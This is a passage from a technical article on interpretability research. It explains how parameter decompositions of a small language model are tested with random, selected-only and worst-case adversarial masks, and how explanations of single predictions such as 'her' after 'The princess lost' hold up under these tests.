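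All four runs also trained on worst-case masks, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect comes from random masks. But Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with VPD or SPD, and SPD uses only random masks. Those models include toy networks and a small language model trained on simple stories.

### Why random masks score better than selected-only masks

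Cross-entropy is 2.84 under random masks, lower than the 2.94 to 3.02 in the selected-only runs, because parts predicted to be unimportant stay on at half strength on average. This makes no difference for a part that really is unimportant. But if the predictor has wrongly marked an important part as unimportant, random masks remove only about half of its contribution.

Suppose the network is choosing between two tokens, and the correct one leads by a score of 3. The network turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so this lead gives the correct token a probability of 0.95. One part supplies 4 points of the lead, but the predictor has given it an importance of 0. Selected-only reconstruction removes the part, so the correct token falls behind by 1 and its probability drops to 0.27. At half strength, the part still supplies 2 points, so the correct token leads by 1 and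 has a probability of 0.73. The network then still favours the correct token, even though the predictor has marked the part that decides the answer as unimportant.

Randomly masking thousands of unimportant parts at once will in practice never come close to removing them all, although removing them all is also permitted. At a typical position, about 9,767 of the live subcomponents have importance 0, and each gets an independent mask drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of these masks is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51, so each draw gives roughly the network with all its unimportant parts at half strength, plus some noise.

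Bushnaq and colleagues found signs of this problem when they trained a second decomposition in the same way but without worst-case masks. Its cross-entropy was worse than the main decomposition's, especially at small values of r, where the unimportant parts are almost off. Training on random masks alone apparently produces decompositions that rely on supposedly unimportant parts being partly on.

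Parts can also be missing because the network has redundant mechanisms. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) points out that current methods look for the smallest set of parts that reproduces the output. If two mechanisms do the same job, one is enough, and the other may end up in the remainder. In the example with a total capped at 1, marking one of the two parts as important keeps the total at 1 whatever the other's mask is, so random ablation would find no error.

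The paper's test for such spares removes a component from two versions of the network, one with only the important parts and one that also has the unimportant parts and the remainder. If removing the component greatly increases the KL divergence in the reduced network but not in the full one, the full network probably contains a substitute. The comparison works only if the removal measurably damages the reduced network without making its behaviour break down. In a toy model of redundancy, the test showed that the decomposition had missed many attention subcomponents. There was preliminary evidence that a decomposition for CSS, the language used to style web pages, was missing mechanisms, but one for the Python libraries numpy and pandas seemed complete. Spares that a decomposition misses matter for unlearning, which aims to erase every copy of a fact.

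### Reading an average over masks

Even a correct decomposition would probably have a random-mask error above zero. When a network stores mechanisms in superposition, the inactive ones still add a little interference to the output. If 100 inactive mechanisms each added or subtracted 0.01, with random signs, random masks would change the output by about 0.06. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest estimating the expected size of this interference and requiring the random-mask error to be no larger than the interference could plausibly cause. An error well above that level would suggest that some parts marked unimportant have real effects.

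A low average limits how often large errors can occur. KL divergence is never negative, so if its average is 0.24, it can be above 2.4 in at most one case in ten and above 24 in at most one in a hundred, where a case is one position with one draw of the masks. These limits apply to uniform random masks on similar text, but not to a deliberately chosen mask, such as one that deletes every part connected with a particular subject, because random draws would almost never produce that combination.

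The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An average of 0.24 could come from every mask giving an error of 0.24, or from one mask in a hundred giving an error of 24 and the rest giving none. Even rarer failures could be just as severe and barely change the average.

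## Searching for the worst permitted removal

Suppose a network's output breaks only when six particular masks are all below 0.1. If the six parts all have importance 0, each random mask falls below 0.1 one time in ten, so a single draw has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the failure. A test with one draw at each of 65,536 positions (128 texts of 512 tokens) would have about a 6 per cent chance of causing it at least once. If the failure required ten low masks, the chance would be one in ten billion per draw.

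Training on random masks would do little to remove such a fault. VPD's training run covers about 13 billion positions, and the six masks would all be low at about 13,000 of them. Even if the KL divergence reached 40 at every one of those positions, this would add only 0.00004 to the average error that training minimizes.

Worst-case ablation instead uses an optimizer to search for the masks that make the error as large as possible. The papers call this adversarial masking. Bushnaq and colleagues report that random masks were enough for many toy networks, but that their attempts on language models showed they had underestimated the importance of the worst case. Their advice on training VPD lists the error under adversarial masking as the most important measure of a decomposition's quality.

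### How the search works

The method is projected gradient ascent. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves the masks in the direction that increases the error fastest, and the projection puts any value that leaves the permitted range back at its edge. A test goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of texts, and record its predictions and the importance of each subcomponent.
2. Choose a starting value of r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and each remainder.
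3. Convert these values into masks with m = g + (1 − g)r, run the masked network, and measure the KL divergence from the original predictions.
4. Calculate how the divergence would respond to a small change in each r.
5. Move each r a short distance in the direction that increases the divergence.
6. Replace any r below 0 with 0 and any r above 1 with 1.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 a fixed number of times, and report the final divergence.

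Step 4 uses the same calculation as ordinary training, but the weights stay fixed and only the masks change. For one subcomponent at one position, the gradient is

∂D/∂r = (1 − g)(v · x)(u · δ)

where x is the activation entering the matrix and δ is the gradient of the divergence D with respect to the matrix's output. The search therefore makes its largest changes to subcomponents that respond strongly to the input and write in a direction that matters for the prediction. If g = 1, the gradient is zero and the search can't affect the subcomponent at all. When several positions share one value of r, their gradients add up.

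The earlier pair of parts, which contribute +10 and −10, together contribute 10m₁ − 10m₂ when masked, and this should be 0. Suppose the search starts at m₁ = 0.6 and m₂ = 0.5, where the error is 1, and moves each mask by 0.1 per update. It raises m₁ and lowers m₂, so the error grows to 3, 5, 7 and 9. The fifth update would take m₁ to 1.1, but the projection keeps it at 1, while m₂ reaches 0. The error is now 10, the largest possible, compared with a typical error of 4.1 under random masks.

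If both masks start at 0.5, the error and its gradient are both zero, so the search never moves. The same happens in a real network if every r starts at 1, because the masked network is then identical to the original and the KL divergence is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

The learning rate sets the size of each update. As a rough rule, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps at about 2, so a search of 20 steps would use a learning rate of 0.1, and a search of 320 steps would use 0.00625. If each update moves r by about the learning rate, r can travel a total distance of about 2, enough to cross its whole range and come back. With a product of 0.2, a value that started at 0.5 could not reach 0 or 1. More steps with smaller updates cover the same distance but let the optimizer tune the masks more precisely.

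### Training masks and test masks

A full search at every training step would take a lot of compute, because each update needs a run of the network and a backward pass to calculate the gradients. With 20 updates per step, VPD's 400,000 training steps would require 8 million runs and as many backward passes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore keep one set of r values throughout training and update it three times per step. The third update uses the gradients from the main training step, so only two require extra passes.

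The set holds about 1.3 billion numbers, because each of the 32,768 positions in a training batch has its own r for every subcomponent and remainder. The values keep their positions in the next batch, so the r values at the tenth position of the first text then apply to the tenth position of a different text. They therefore can't adapt closely to any one text, and the updates favour values that do damage across many texts.

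Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictor to reduce the error, while the mask optimizer adjusts the masks to increase it. Training still includes random masks, with equal weight. Bushnaq and colleagues include them mainly to keep training from stalling early on, but also to keep it from improving the worst case at the expense of typical masks. At the end of training, the worst-case error made up about 70 per cent of the combined penalty from the two kinds of mask.

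The final training error under the persistent masks was 0.57, while a fresh search on evaluation text gave 0.93. The training error can't serve as a test result because the decomposition was trained against those same masks. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training might trap the mask optimizer at a local maximum, where every small change to the masks lowers the error even though other masks would give a much higher one. The training error would then be low because the masks had stopped improving, not necessarily because the decomposition was good.

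The persistent masks also adapt slowly. Their learning rate is 0.01, so three updates move each r by roughly 0.03 at most. They would need about 67 batches to move as far as the rule allows a fresh search to move on a single batch. The training loss also masks only a random selection of the 24 matrices at a time, so any one run omits many possible combinations of removals.

For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues restart the search with new r values on every batch and use more updates. All texts in the batch share the same r for a given subcomponent, so that the search finds faults that recur across texts, not ones specific to a single text.

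### What longer searches found

Bushnaq and colleagues ran searches of five lengths on the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, using a batch of 128 evaluation texts. The last column below converts each resulting KL divergence into the probability that the masked network would assign to the next token if the original network were practically certain of that token.

| Search steps | KL divergence | Equivalent probability for a token the original was certain of |
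|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| 160 | 25.3 | 1 in 93 billion |
| 320 | 40.2 | 1 in 290 million billion |

After 20 steps, the error is already about 3.5 times the random-mask error of 0.24, though part of this gap may arise because the random test masks only about half the matrices on average. The network still works to some extent, and Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised that the text it generated under 20-step masks was not entirely nonsensical. They attribute this to the fact that the search can alter only parts that the predictor rates as unimportant.

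The results for 160 and 320 steps are much worse than guessing. A network that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a KL divergence from the original of

ln 50,277 − H

where H is the entropy of the original's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Entropy is never negative, so the divergence is at most 10.8. If the original network is about as uncertain as its cross-entropy of 2.71 suggests, uniform guessing would average about 8.1. The 80-step result is roughly half that. At 160 steps it is about three times as high, so the masked network must be giving extremely low probabilities to tokens that the original expected.

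Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives an even higher divergence, about 67.2, according to Goodfire's online version of the paper. The embedding and unembedding presumably stay in place, because without them every token would get the same score and the divergence could not exceed 10.8. The model uses one matrix for both, so with its layers zeroed it probably predicts, very confidently, that each token will repeat. The 320-step search reaches 60 per cent of the 67.2 figure by removing only parts that are supposed to make no difference.

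Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the decomposition is somewhat robust to searches of about 20 steps and not at all robust to searches of 160 or more. They say that some removals of unimportant subcomponents drastically alter the output, although they neither expect nor want robustness to unlimited searching. The error was still rising when the longest search ended. It grew by nearly 60 per cent between 160 and 320 steps, so 40.2 is probably well below the maximum.

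### Training without worst-case masks

The control run mentioned earlier was trained without the worst-case loss but with every other setting the same, and it did worse than the main decomposition at small values of r. Random masks almost never make r small for thousands of parts at once, whereas an optimizer can push r towards 0 for all of them whenever doing so increases the error.

This is good evidence that random masks leave a gap in training, because lowering r is enough to expose the fault, without an elaborate search. But it doesn't show how well each decomposition resists a search of a given length. Testing that would mean running the same searches on both decompositions, from 20 to 320 steps, and comparing the errors at each length.

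Bushnaq and colleagues also write that a search can find masks with "worse-than-random" reconstruction when training has not included such masks. If they mean worse than random guessing, a search of 160 steps also finds such masks for their main decomposition. Worst-case training would then only make severe failures take longer to find, which may still be valuable but is a smaller gain than removing them.

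Leaving the worst-case error out of the control run without changing any other setting also makes accuracy count for less relative to the importance penalties, because VPD gives the worst-case error and the random-mask error a weight of 0.5 each. Training may then have pushed more importances towards 0, which would make the network less accurate with its unimportant parts off. A second control with a higher weight on the random-mask error, or a weaker importance penalty, could separate this effect from the effect of the masks themselves. The two decompositions would need a similar L0 for a fair comparison.

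The same kind of search can also test an explanation of a single prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an explanation that predicted the right token under selected-only masks but failed completely under worst-case masks.

### Why a low error may only mean a weak search

If r* is the set of values that a search ends with, then

D(r*) ≤ max D(r)

where the maximum is over all permitted values of r. The result of a search is therefore a lower bound on the worst error. A high result settles the matter, since anyone can run the network with the same masks and confirm the failure. A low result could mean that the decomposition is robust, or that the search was too weak to find the failures.

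A weak search can greatly underestimate the worst-case error. In the table, stopping at 20 steps would have given an error of 0.83 for a decomposition whose worst-case error is at least 40.2, nearly 50 times as high.

Adding steps doesn't help where the gradient is zero, so a worst-case search can miss a failure that a much simpler test finds. Suppose six parts, all with importance 0, each add 1 to a total, and a later layer caps the total at 0.5. With random starting masks, the parts add up to about 3, far above the cap. Small changes to the masks then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero for all six parts and the search doesn't change their masks. Random draws would expose the fault only about once in 46,000 tries. Selected-only reconstruction finds it immediately, because removing all six parts takes the total to 0.

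Real networks seldom have perfectly flat caps, but they do have nearly flat regions. An attention head uses a softmax to divide its attention between positions, and when nearly all of it goes to one position, small changes to the scores make little difference. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that gradients through such a saturated softmax tend to underestimate the effect of removing an earlier part. They are discussing how to trace influence between subcomponents, but the mask search also relies on gradients through the same functions.

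The optimizer also maximizes the average divergence across positions, so it can miss rare but severe failures. Masks that raised the divergence to 40 at 1 per cent of positions and had no effect elsewhere would score 0.4. The search would instead select masks that raised it to 0.8 everywhere, although the first set might worry a user more.

### The same mistake in image classification

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into these problems years before anyone applied such searches to parameter decompositions. In the early 2010s, they discovered that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, could make a network misclassify it. Many groups then proposed defences and tested them by using gradients to search for harmful changes. The search was essentially the one described above, except that it varied each pixel by a small permitted amount instead of varying each mask between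 0 and 1.

Many of the defences made harmful images harder to find but did not eliminate them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unhelpful to an attacker. They designed attacks to get round these gradients and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

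Testers responded with repeated and more varied attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2017) restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual images to check whether the starting point mattered much. The final errors were similar, which suggested that a typical start was good enough for their networks. Croce and Hein (2020) later combined several attacks, including one that used no gradients, and ran them on more than 50 published models. All but one had lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported.

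VPD could in principle develop the same problem, because its training rewards anything that lowers the error its mask optimizer finds, including making the gradients around the current masks less informative. The published results don't suggest that this has happened on a large scale, since longer gradient searches continued to find much larger errors. If a future decomposition's error stayed low at 320 steps, there would be more reason to suspect this problem.

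### Checks on the search

Before taking a low worst-case error as evidence for a decomposition, a tester should check that the search could have found a fault. The experience with image classifiers suggests most of these checks:

- Double the number of steps until the error stops rising. Bushnaq and colleagues expect deeper models to need more steps, so a number that was enough for a four-layer model may be too low for a larger one.
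- Repeat the search from several random starting points, and also from r = 0, where all the unimportant parts are off. Report the largest error found, not the average over starts.
- Try several learning rates, since the rule that steps times learning rate should be about 2 is only a rough guide.
- Run a search that doesn't use gradients. It could, for example, switch random groups of parts on or off and keep any change that increases the error. If it finds larger errors than the gradient search, the gradients are probably misleading.
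- Compare the result with the errors from random masks and selected-only reconstruction on the same texts. Both use permitted masks (provided any rounding keeps every part with an importance above 0), so a search that ends with a lower error than either has failed to find the worst case.
- Set all the importances to 0 and search again. With every part now open to removal, the search should be able to ruin the output, and if it can't, there is something wrong with it.
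- Plant a fault. Add a rank-one matrix and its exact negative to the decomposition, both with importance 0. The sum of the weights and the selected-only error stay the same, but the search should detect the pair if the matrix is large enough to affect the output.
- Look at the errors at individual positions, because a moderate average can include a few complete failures.

Like a selected-only error, a worst-case error means little without its L0, because the search can't alter subcomponents with an importance of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues list L0 as their other main measure and say it should be well below the rank of the original matrices for the decomposition to be a useful simplification. In their main decomposition, an average of 205 subcomponents are important across 24 matrices, or about 8.5 per matrix, whereas a typical MLP matrix in the model has a rank of 768. The search could therefore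 alter many subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues call their search "relatively primitive" and expect that better ones are possible. One idea is to focus on combinations of subcomponents that are important for other texts in the same batch. This would directly test whether subcomponents that the network needs for one text disrupt its predictions on another. The current decomposition would still fail under a better search, because the masks found in 160 and 320 steps are permitted and ruin the output. But a better search could help train a more robust decomposition, and it would make a low error on that decomposition easier to believe.

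## Deciding how much robustness to require

The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model fails under long searches, but Bushnaq and colleagues write that complete robustness "would not necessarily be desirable". Requiring it would rule out some decompositions that most researchers would call correct. Some robustness is still needed, because a loose standard lets through decompositions that have nothing to do with how the network works.

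### Combining explanations of different inputs

The main argument for a strict standard is that researchers want to combine explanations. Each explanation covers a single input and consists of the parts of the decomposition that are important on that input. To understand how a network closes brackets in general, a researcher would have to explain many prompts with open brackets and merge the results. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to extend this approach from narrow behaviours like bracket closing to broader ones, and eventually to the whole model.

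Suppose S₁ is the set of parts that are important on input x₁, and S₂ is the set for x₂. The two explanations combine if the parts in either set, all turned on together, still give the right output on both inputs:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

where f(x | S) is the output on x with only the parts in S turned on.

This follows from the condition over all masks. On x₁, any part that belongs to S₂ but not S₁ has importance 0, so its mask can be 0 or 1. One permitted mask therefore keeps only S₁, and another keeps everything in S₁ and S₂. Both must reproduce the original output, so their outputs must agree. The same reasoning applies to x₂ and any number of further inputs, because each new explanation only turns on more parts.

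The lookup table described earlier fails this requirement. Part A explains the input (1, 0) and part C explains (1, 1), but turning on both gives the wrong output on each input. On (1, 1), for example, the output is (4, 3) instead of (2, 3). The sound decomposition into A and B avoids this problem because A explains (1, 0), B explains (0, 1), and each part outputs zero on the other's input.

Braun and colleagues gave a related example in 2025 that is harder to detect because it would also work on new text. Every part except one is a complete set of weights for an expert network, which performs one of the original network's tasks using a method unrelated to the original's. As in the lookup table, a leftover part makes the parts sum exactly to the original weights, and a single expert is enough to match the original's performance on any input. But if one expert translates French and another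 does arithmetic, adding their weights will generally produce a network that can do neither.

Combining explanations requires robustness to only some masks. In these masks, every part is fully on or fully off, and any extra parts that are on are important for some other input. A tester could check this by taking two texts, turning on only the parts that are important for either text, and measuring the KL divergence on each. A batch of 128 texts has 8,128 such pairs. Success with pairs would not guarantee success with larger combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for explanations to combine, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness this takes.

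### Noise from unused circuits

The argument against full strictness is based on the noise that unused mechanisms, or circuits, add to the output of a network with superposition. In theoretical models of such networks, this noise does little harm because it is uncorrelated between circuits and mostly cancels out.

Suppose a network is predicting which of two tokens comes next, and the circuits it uses give the correct token a logit lead of 5, or a probability of 0.993. Another 10,000 circuits are unused. Half add 0.01 to the lead and half subtract 0.01, so their total effect is zero. Most researchers would want a decomposition to mark all 10,000 as unimportant.

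Random masks do little harm. Each mask again has a variance of 1/12, so the lead typically shifts by

√(10,000 × 0.01² / 12) ≈ 0.29

If the lead falls by that much, the correct token still has a probability of 0.991. But the masks may also remove all 5,000 circuits that add to the lead and keep all 5,000 that subtract from it. The lead then falls by 5,000 × 0.01 = 50, and the probability of the correct token drops to almost zero. The decomposition fails the strict test even though it identifies every circuit correctly.

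When Braun and colleagues proposed the strict condition, they expected networks of this kind to satisfy it to within roughly the noise in the network's own output. If the 10,000 signs were random instead of exactly balanced, that noise would typically be about 1. The error stays within this limit under random masks but reaches about fifty times the limit under the worst masks.

The problem remains even with nonlinear layers. The same theories predict that noise reaches the neurons, which then filter it out. A neuron that outputs zero until its input reaches 2 would block noise of 0.29, but not a shift of 50.

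A decomposition could pass the strict test by marking more circuits as important. To keep the largest possible shift to 1, it could mark at most 100 circuits of each sign as unimportant. The other 9,800 would count as important on this input even though they do nothing useful, and the explanation would no longer be short.

Explanations of different inputs would still combine in this network. Turning on the circuits that other inputs need, and leaving the rest off, removes both positive and negative noise. So the lead would typically change by 0.5 or less, as long as the circuits' noise on this input is unrelated to which other inputs use them. Full robustness is therefore sufficient for explanations to combine, but not necessary.

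### Sharing one set of removals across a batch

In evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues share each r across all the texts in a batch, which makes it hard for the search to fit its masks to the noise in one text. The importances still vary between texts, so a subcomponent stays fully on wherever its importance is 1.

They justify the shared values with an example of editing. Suppose someone tries to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing some subcomponents that are important only in biological contexts. The same removal applies to every text the model processes. That removal is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, the model would misbehave only on that text. A systematic fault in the decomposition could change the model's behaviour on many texts unrelated to biology.

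The previous example shows how much sharing helps. Suppose each unused circuit still adds or subtracts 0.01, but its sign is random and independent on each of B inputs. Removing a circuit now lowers the lead on some inputs and raises it on others. The best the search can do is to remove the circuits that add to the lead on most of the inputs. A circuit's average contribution over the batch is 0.01 times the average of B random signs, and the average of B random signs has a typical size of about √(2/(πB)). About half the circuits have a positive average, so removing them lowers the average lead by roughly

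5,000 × 0.01 × √(2/(πB)) ≈ 40/√B

A systematic fault does not shrink in this way. The table compares the noise with two parts, both marked unimportant, that contribute +10 and −10 on every input. (It uses exact averages, which differ from the formula for very small batches.)

| Inputs sharing the removals | Largest average shift from noise | Largest average shift from the faulty pair |
|---|---|---|
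| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 10 |
| 16 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 64 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 128 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 1,024 | 1.2 | 10 |

With one input, the noise hides the fault. With 128, the fault has nearly three times the effect of the noise.

These figures are for shifts in one fixed direction, but the KL divergence counts changes in either direction. Removing 5,000 circuits with random signs moves the lead by about 0.7 on each input, up on some and down on others, regardless of batch size. Sharing therefore reduces the error towards the level of ordinary noise, but not to zero.

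The signs may also not be independent in a real network. Texts on the same subject activate similar features, so an unused circuit could push the output in the same direction on all of them. A batch of 128 Python files might then restrict the search only slightly more than a few varied texts would.

A tester could separate noise from systematic faults by finding the worst masks on one batch and then applying them to new texts. In the example, the average shift from noise would fall to about zero, while the faulty pair would still cause a shift of 10. The searches that ruined the 67-million-parameter model's output used the same removals across 128 texts, so noise in individual texts probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Applying the same masks to other texts would show how much of the failure is systematic.

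Bushnaq and colleagues would ideally share the removals across the whole dataset, but that would take too much compute in training. When they study a single prompt, they cannot share the removals at all, so they let the search change only the subcomponents to which the predictor gave some importance on that prompt, and draw the other masks at random. In the example, the search could no longer change the 10,000 unused circuits, and the shift would fall back to about 0.29. However, the search can't find faults among the subcomponents it isn't allowed to change.

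### Testing parts separately or in groups

The tests mask each rank-one subcomponent separately, even if several of them form one mechanism. Suppose the +10 and −10 contributions come from two subcomponents of one mechanism, on inputs where that mechanism is unnecessary. Masking them separately can cause an error of 10, so the mechanism fails. If they share a mask value m, they contribute 10m − 10m = 0 for any m, so it passes.

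Testing with separate masks is always at least as strict as testing with a shared mask. Two separate masks can take any pair of values in a square, while a shared mask only covers the square's diagonal, so the output can be correct for every shared mask value and still be wrong elsewhere in the square.

Grouping also limits the effect of noise. If the 10,000 unused circuits came in groups of four, with independent signs within each group, much of the noise in each group would cancel. The largest shift the search could cause on one input would fall from 50 to 18.8, the same reduction as from sharing removals across four inputs.

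Putting two parts that cancel into one group does not always hide a fault, as the lookup table shows. Grouping C with the leftover part makes them harmless on (1, 0), because they sum to zero. But C was the only important part on (1, 1), and the group that now contains it contributes nothing there, so the output is (0, 0) instead of (2, 3). Grouping can also make an explanation longer, because Bushnaq and colleagues count a whole group as important whenever any of its subcomponents is.

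They don't know whether separate testing causes substantial problems in practice. Repeating the tests with their existing groups might not settle the question, because their clustering procedure only compares importances at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions. They also did not tune the procedure carefully. They suggest that future methods could form the groups during training and use them to choose the masks, which might also allow shorter explanations.

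### Robustness to the removals people would make

Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They propose asking which removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs the result matters. A decomposition is robust enough if those removals are unlikely to include one that breaks it. An occasional failure may be tolerable if it affects only a few inputs and the edited model behaves as expected on the rest.

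In the noise example, suppose someone removes 500 of the unused circuits because they concern biology. If this choice has nothing to do with the signs of their noise, the lead changes by about 0.22. Removing them would reduce the lead from 5 to zero only if all 500 added to it, and the chance of picking such a set by accident is less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰.

The unused circuits still affect the output slightly, so Bushnaq and colleagues concede that an explanation without them is only "mostly" faithful. They think this is usually acceptable, because the explanation is much shorter and still predicts what happens in almost every case they might care about.

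This criterion suits a planned edit, because the editor can try the same removal on relevant texts and measure the damage. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a decomposition describes the network correctly but has no particular removal in mind. The same decomposition could be adequate for erasing the model's knowledge of biology but not for changing how it closes brackets.

People also don't choose removals at random. Suppose two parts that cancel each other out both concern biology, but a researcher has recognised only one of them as biological. Removing that part and keeping the other is a realistic edit, and it would cause the kind of failure that random masks rarely produce when many parts have to be off together. A list of realistic removals therefore has to allow for mistakes in how people interpret the parts.

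The verdict also depends on how the tester sets up the search. The number of steps greatly changes the result, as the earlier searches showed, and the batch size can too. In the noise example, increasing the batch from 16 inputs to 1,024 cuts the shift from noise by a factor of eight without any change to the decomposition. Two research groups could therefore report very different errors for equally good decompositions. A fair comparison would need the same texts, batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and the same rule for whether token positions share their removals.

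Even with all of these fixed, researchers have not agreed on how much error a decomposition can have and still pass. The limit suggested earlier for random masks, based on the expected noise, could in principle be extended to searches. This would require knowing the number of unused circuits, the size of their noise and how strongly that noise is correlated between texts, and nobody knows these for a real language model.

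Another possibility is to treat importance as a matter of degree instead of nearly all or nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that some subcomponents affect the output more than others, and that those with the least effect should be dropped first. They suggest training a predictor to estimate how accurate an explanation must be before it needs to include each subcomponent. A single decomposition could then provide a short, rough explanation of a prediction or a longer, more accurate one. In the noise example, the 10,000 unused circuits would appear only in the longest explanations.

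## Testing an explanation of one prediction

The importances discussed so far cover everything a network predicts at every position in a text. Explaining only why the 67-million-parameter model continued "The princess lost" with "her" requires far fewer parts, because many of the important ones matter only for other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore recalculate the importances for a single prediction, and the parts that remain important form an explanation of it. For this prompt, the explanation had six parts when they ignored the worst case and 150 when they took it into account.

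### Recalculating the importances

The subcomponents and the network's weights stay fixed, and only the importances change:

1. Run the importance predictor on the prompt. Every subcomponent with an importance above 0 at some position becomes a candidate there. All the others keep an importance of 0 throughout.
2. Give each candidate an adjustable importance, starting from the predictor's value.
3. Convert the current importances into masks, run the masked network, and record the probability q that it gives to the chosen token.
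4. Adjust the importances by gradient descent to reduce −ln(q) + λP, where P is a penalty on importances above 0 and λ sets its weight.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times, then keep the candidates whose importance is still above 0.

A candidate is kept if dropping it would raise −ln(q) by more than it would reduce the penalties. "The princess lost" has three tokens, so at the average of 205 important subcomponents per position, there would be about 600 candidates at the start.

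The two versions of the procedure differ in step 3. The selected-only version uses the importances as masks. The stricter version gives equal weight to random masks and masks from a worst-case search. The search changes only the candidates' masks, to avoid exploiting noise in the unused parts. It makes four updates with a learning rate of 1, which is large enough for one update to move a mask across its whole range.

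The optimizer can no longer change the subcomponents, so it can't invent new ones as in the lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues used both versions on the same prompts to find out whether this restriction is enough or the stricter version is also needed.

### Six parts or 150

The network gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". To do so, it has to predict a pronoun, retain the word "princess" and associate it with female pronouns.

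The selected-only version produced an easy-to-follow explanation. Four of its six parts carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost". Two of these are in the layer 0 MLP and two in the layer 3 attention matrices. The other two parts, in the layer 2 MLP, respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely.

The table gives the probability of the target word under each kind of mask. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

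| Target word | Masks used to find the explanation | Parts | Selected-only | Random | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" (original 0.586) | Selected-only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her" (original 0.586) | Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| "her" (original 0.586) | Random and worst-case | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his" (original 0.512) | Random and worst-case | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

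The six-part explanation works well with all other parts turned off, and even better under random masks. But four updates of the search were enough to find permitted masks under which the prediction of "her" almost disappears. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, from the first two results alone, one might conclude that the six parts do all the important work and the others only interfere. An explanation found with random masks alone failed just as badly under the search.

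The 150-part explanation is much more robust, though its worst-case score of 0.443 is below the original 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanation still misses some of the relevant computation. The search was also very short, at four updates, so the true worst case could be well below 0.443.

The penalty weight λ was also different, at 1.0 for the six-part explanation and 0.09 for the 150-part one, so the heavier penalty may account for some of the difference in size. It probably doesn't account for most of the difference, because a weight of 0.1 gave 14 parts with selected-only masks on the bracket prompt described below, and the same weight gave 162 parts with worst-case masks for a closely related prediction.

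The last row of the table is for the prompt "The prince lost his crown." Of the 150 parts in the explanation of "her", 95 also appear at the same position in the explanation of "his", including those that respond to the verb. As expected, the parts that carry the information that the subject is female are absent from the explanation of "his". It is hard to judge whether 95 is high, because nobody has reported how much two explanations of the same prediction would overlap if the procedure were run from different starting points.

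### Why a higher score than the original is a warning sign

An explanation should account for what the network does, and the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586, so an explanation that gives it 0.895 is not better for being higher. If the parts outside the explanation made no difference, every permitted mask would give about 0.586. The higher probability therefore shows, without any search, that some of the removed parts matter because they make "her" less likely.

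The procedure encourages this kind of error. The term −ln(q) is lowest when q is 1, so the optimizer can improve its score by dropping parts that support other words.

A small example (with invented numbers) shows how this leads to a failure in the worst case. Suppose the network is choosing between "her" and one rival word, and three parts affect the lead that "her" has over the rival:

- A adds 3 to the lead.
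- B subtracts 10, because it supports the rival.
- C adds 7.35, because it suppresses the rival.

Together they give a lead of 0.35, or a probability of 0.59 for "her", which is close to the real network's. The table shows the results when the explanation is A alone and when it is A and C.

| Parts marked as important | Selected-only | Worst permitted masks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| A and C | 1.00 | 0.59 |

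If the explanation contains only A, the selected-only run removes both B, which supports the rival, and C, which suppresses it, so "her" scores well above the rival. The worst masks restore B without C, and "her" scores 7 below the rival. Adding C to the explanation prevents this, because C then stays on whenever B is on. But it also raises the selected-only score even further above the original, because C suppresses the rival while B is still removed.

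The real results have the same pattern. The 150-part explanation is far more robust than the six-part one but overshoots by more, with a score of 1.000. This is probably because it includes many parts that suppress rival words and leaves out the parts that support them. It would then explain why "her" stays likely against opposition, but not why the network gives 41 per cent of the probability to other words.

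KL divergence reveals the overshoot. If we treat all the other words as a single alternative, the divergence from the original prediction is 0.32 for the six-part explanation with selected-only masks and about 2.5 for the 150-part one. These values are lower bounds on the full divergence. By this measure, the larger explanation is a much worse account of the network's uncertainty. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the procedure can use KL divergence at the chosen position instead of −ln(q), though their case studies all use −ln(q). In the small example, using KL divergence would make B important too, and every permitted mask would then give 0.59.

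### What suffices and what is involved

As a set of importances, the six-part explanation is false, because the search found permitted masks under which it fails. It is still true that these six parts can produce "her" when the rest are off, as the selected-only run showed. With only the same six parts on at the same positions, the network also predicts "her" after a new prompt, "The lady lost", with a probability of 0.895. Under random masks, however, the probability on that prompt is only 0.275.

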